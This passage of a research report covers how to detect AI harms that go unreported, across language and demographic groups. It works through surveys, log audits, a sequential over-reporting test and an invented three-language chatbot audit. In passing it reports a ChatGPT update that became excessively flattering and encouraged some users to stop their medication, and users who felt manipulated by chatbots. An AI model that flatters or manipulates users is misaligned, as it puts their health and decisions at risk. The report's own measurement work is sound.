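The UK survey also asked about four online harms that may have involved AI. The researchers invited 5,650 people from a randomly recruited panel in October and November 2024, and 3,513 answered, 222 of them by telephone. About 61% had encountered false information at least a few times, 58% financial fraud, 58% deepfakes and 39% content promoting violence, abuse or hate. For each harm, at least 20% were unsure whether what they had come across was made with AI.

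These figures measure exposure more than injury, because the survey counts watching a deepfake of a politician the same as losing money to one. The four harms also leave out bad advice from chatbots and unfair automated decisions. Women reported less exposure than men, perhaps because some women avoid posting online to protect themselves. If so, the lower figure could reflect a harm that the survey did not measure.

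The Ada Lovelace Institute tried unusually hard to include groups that surveys often miss, but still struggled. It compared nine survey companies and chose the best one, whose panel had only 353 Black members. It invited them all, and 198 answered. A sample that size has a margin of error of at least 7 percentage points. The researchers also think they under-represented people with few digital skills.

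Other surveys have similar gaps. Pew Research Center surveyed Americans about chatbots in June 2026, and its figures for Asian adults represent only those who speak English. CDEI's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a UK government survey of 4,000 people, addresses one such gap by adding 200 interviews with adults who are largely offline.

The wording of questions affects the answers, as the redesigned US crime survey showed. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 22% of US adults who used chatbots had felt manipulated. But most users in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) recalled no earlier bad experience with generative AI. The samples differ, but a specific question may also remind people of events that a general one does not. The second study also gave participants scenarios based on real incidents, and for some scenarios the risks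 they mentioned most did not include the harm that had occurred.

A better survey would copy the crime survey. Interviewers would ask about particular events, such as acting on a chatbot's medical advice and becoming ill, and then ask whether the person told anyone. The survey would run every year in several languages. Its main drawback is the number of interviews needed. If 5% of a language group had suffered a harm and 10% of those had reported it, 1,000 interviews would find about 50 victims and 5 reporters. The reporting rate could then be anywhere from about 2% to 18%. Narrowing that range to 7% to 13% would take about 7,700 interviews in that language alone. However the questions were worded, the survey would miss harms that victims never noticed.

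### Searching for harm that nobody reports

Researchers can look for complaints people have already posted elsewhere. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) searched 18 months of Reddit posts and accepted many irrelevant ones to avoid missing new kinds of harm. Users described wasted hours, incorrect tax advice and a general loss of trust in information, few of which news databases would record. Dai, Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where posts on therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024. Researchers could have spotted this change almost as it happened, but they could not have determined how common such use was.

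Social media misses some failures because a failure has to interest other people before it spreads. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Users posted so many examples that OpenAI reversed the update within about a week. A serious error that affects only Somali speakers would probably not get as much attention, partly because Reddit is mostly in English.

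Companies can search their own conversation logs for harm without relying on complaints. Anthropic's system Clio sorts conversations with its chatbot Claude into groups of similar ones, which Claude then labels. These groups show what people use Claude for, but someone still has to judge whether the answers were harmful. A company could use software to remove names and other identifying details, then ask bilingual reviewers to read a random sample of conversations in each language.

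Reviewers will disagree about difficult cases. Pairs of clinicians who read the Human Line Project accounts agreed in 71% of cases on whether the person had delusions, and a third clinician settled the disagreements. The pairs' kappa was 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Reviewers also see only what the chatbot wrote, so they cannot tell whether the user acted on it.

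Outside auditors without access to logs can put the same questions to a chatbot in many languages and compare the answers. For a hiring or lending system, they can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or language. These tests are easy to repeat after each update. But a carefully translated question differs from what a worried person types on a phone, perhaps in dialect or a mixture of two languages, so auditors should include questions written by speakers of each language.

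### Publishing how many people use a system

These counts can't be turned into rates without exposure figures, which companies rarely publish. Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate how many Americans used chatbots. For January 2024, they multiplied ChatGPT's 140 million weekly users by an 18% US share, then divided by ChatGPT's roughly 75% share of chatbot web traffic, which gave about 34 million. The same method gave about 243 million for December 2025. Outsiders would need another guess to extend this estimate to Vietnamese speakers.

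A company could publish the number of conversations by country and language every three months, rounding the figures and merging very small groups to protect privacy. This would cost little, but companies may see the figures as commercial secrets, so a regulator might have to require publication. Some figures would still be misleading. Many people who speak another language at home write to chatbots in English because they expect better answers, and the company would count them as English speakers. If other businesses build the model into their own products, its developer may not know who the users are.

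### Testing whether one group files too many reports

Once exposure figures exist, an analyst can check whether a group files more than its share of reports. Dai and colleagues, who defined the report-to-incidence ratio described earlier, designed a test for this that runs as reports arrive.

1. The analyst lists the groups to watch, such as every combination of language and age. One person can belong to several groups.
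2. For each group, the analyst finds its share of the people exposed, μ₀.
3. The analyst chooses β. A group becomes a concern when its share of the reports is more than β times its share of the people exposed.
4. Each new report raises or lowers every group's score.
5. The test flags a group when its score passes a threshold, which is higher when there are more groups.

One version treats the score as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 and bets before each report that it will come from the group:

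new score = old score × (1 + λ(x − βμ₀))

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. Suppose the group makes up 20% of users and β is 1.5, so it would cause concern if the group filed more than 30% of reports. With λ at 0.5, each report from the group multiplies the score by 1.35, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.85. If the group files exactly 30% of reports, the average multiplier is 1, so the gambler has no advantage.

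The threshold is the number of groups divided by the accepted chance of a false alarm. For three groups and a 10% chance, it is 30. If the group files 50% of reports, its score will typically reach 30 after about 50 reports. A group that makes up 2% of users and files 5% of reports is over-represented to the same degree, but its score would take about 630 reports to reach 30. Small language groups therefore wait longest for an alarm. In the actual test, λ changes after each report based on the evidence so far.

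The test is guaranteed to flag a group only rarely if its true share of reports is within the limit, however often the analyst checks the data. Dai and colleagues applied it to VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β set at 2, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports. Later studies confirmed that these groups were most at risk. But someone first had to suspect myocarditis, and the test could not compare ethnic groups because the VAERS data did not include ethnicity.

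### What unequal reporting does to the guarantee

The guarantee covers shares of reports, and says nothing by itself about harm. The two are linked by a simple relation:

share of reports ÷ share of users = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk compares the group's risk with the average, and relative reporting compares the group's report-to-incidence ratio with the average. The groups in the table are invented, and β is 1.2.

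| Relative risk | Relative reporting | Share of reports ÷ share of users | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | Yes |

As in the phone company example, the test misses a badly harmed group that seldom complains and flags a safer group that complains more. Raising β would prevent some of these false alarms, but the test would miss more harm to groups that seldom complain and take longer to raise an alarm. In a simulation with 183,000 refused mortgage applications and 115 groups, where every refused applicant complained, the first alarm came after about 500 reports with β at 1.2 and about 10,000 with β at 1.8.

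The mortgage simulation did not test this weakness. Dai and colleagues counted a refusal as harm only if the applicant had a healthy level of debt, and made the chance of complaining depend on the applicant's finances. As a result, harmed applicants were equally likely to complain whatever their race, age or sex, though the groups differed in how many unjustified complaints they made.

Analysts can still learn from groups the test does not flag. If a group files far less than its share of reports, its members may be safe, or they may be harmed and not reporting it. An audit of their conversations could show which.

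### Objections to collecting more reports

Easier reporting could bring many careless or automated complaints. Dai and colleagues give a formula that shows how false reports weaken the evidence of harm. Let t be the chance that a harmed member of a group reports, and f the chance that an unharmed member does, both divided by the population's average reporting rate. If a group is flagged when its reporting rate reaches β times that average, its harm rate is at least (β − f) / (t − f). With β at 1.5, t at 2 and f at 1, at least half of the group has suffered harm. If false reports push f up to 1.5, the minimum falls to zero, and the flag no longer shows that anyone in the group was harmed.

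Fake reports can also make a group that rarely reports harm seem to report it often. If speakers of one language file 10 genuine reports about 1,000 harms and a script adds 200 fake ones in that language, the group's reporting rate will seem to be 21% instead of 1%. Companies can limit the number of reports per account and check a random sample of reports. Dai, Raji and colleagues also mention paying only for reports found to describe a real problem.

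Strict filters can also exclude people reporting their own experiences. The Human Line Project's form received 237 responses. In removing duplicates, empty forms and accounts with too little detail, the researchers excluded 31% of the first-hand responses but only 10% of those from other people. Someone who is ill, upset or writing in a second language may leave out details, so it would be better to ask a follow-up question before rejecting a short report.

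Another objection is that recording ethnicity or language exposes people who have reason to be afraid. A report in a rare language from a small town on a known date could identify its author even if it gave no name. The body collecting reports can reduce the risk by storing the region instead of the town, making the ethnicity question optional and publishing no figure based on fewer than ten people. The ten-person minimum hides the smallest groups, but combining several years of data may make them large enough to publish. Not recording ethnicity or language at all would repeat the FDA's problem with blank fields.

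Using the weights that Raval derived from fraud cases to correct AI complaint counts can at most suggest how large the gap in reporting might be until someone measures it. Those weights describe neighborhoods, depend partly on how Black and Hispanic areas complain about nine frauds, and include none for Vietnamese or Somali speakers. The different pattern in the crime survey is another reason for caution.

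Finally, staff who read complaints about bad advice are not working on more severe risks, such as AI agents that break into computer systems. Public reports would do little to reveal those risks, as the breach of Australia's Medicare portal showed, so companies need to monitor for them separately. But some deaths and serious illnesses begin in ordinary conversations, as the flattering ChatGPT update and the accounts of delusions show. Auditing one chatbot also takes a few hundred hours, which is little for a company with millions of users.

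### An audit of one chatbot in three languages

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers questions about health insurance and public benefits in English, Spanish and Vietnamese. The company wants to know whether its complaints system misses any of these language groups. The numbers in this example are invented. The EU's AI Act and its code of practice require some companies to monitor their systems after release, but Mengesha and colleagues note that neither sets out a method for analyzing the data.

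The auditor first writes down exactly what to count. Mengesha and colleagues recommend a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. Here the auditor asks, for each language, how many of the conversations about benefits or insurance in a three-month period contain an error that could make the user lose money or care.

The company then supplies the number of such conversations in each language. The auditor draws a random sample of 1,000 per language and removes identifying details. Two bilingual reviewers read each conversation separately, and a third settles disagreements. At five minutes per reading, the first two readings take 500 hours. The auditor also counts the reports that users filed about errors of this kind in the same three months, and checks that they are genuine.

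| | English | Spanish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 800,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| Harmful errors in 1,000 sampled conversations | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Estimated harmful errors in all conversations | 16,000 | 4,500 | 3,000 |
| Reports from users | 800 | 90 | 9 |
| Reports per 1,000 conversations | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Reports per 1,000 harmful errors | 50 | 20 | 3 |
| Reporting rate relative to English (95% interval) | 1 | 0.40 (0.22 to 0.73) | 0.06 (0.03 to 0.14) |

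The Vietnamese version looks safest when measured by reports per 1,000 conversations, although its error rate is three times that of the English version. Comparing reports per 1,000 harmful errors reveals which groups the system misses. The auditor should conclude that it misses a group if the whole interval in the last row lies below 1, as it does for Spanish and Vietnamese. Dai and colleagues' test would not flag Vietnamese speakers, who account for 5% of conversations but 1% of reports. With β at 1, it could flag English speakers, who had the lowest error rate.

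The auditor next needs to learn why the reports are missing. After a random sample of conversations, the company could ask users in the chat, in their own language, whether the answer caused a problem and whether they knew how to report it. If Vietnamese speakers notice problems as often as others but don't know where to complain, a notice or an easier form should help. If they know where to complain but don't, a community group may help more. If they seldom notice the errors, the company will have to keep finding them through audits.

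To test a new form, the company could offer it to a random half of the Vietnamese speakers. At the current rate, each half would file only four or five reports in three months. A tenfold increase would be obvious at once, but detecting a doubling reliably would take more than a year.

The plan misses people who use the chatbot in English although they speak Vietnamese better, and people who gave up on it. It could also overcount harmful errors in Vietnamese if the Vietnamese reviewers were stricter than the English ones. To check, the auditor could translate 100 conversations in each direction and have both teams score them. In this example, the conclusion would hold even if the true error rate were the same in both languages. There would then be 1,000 harmful errors in Vietnamese instead of 3,000, and the reporting rate, 9 in 1,000, would still be less than a fifth of the English rate.
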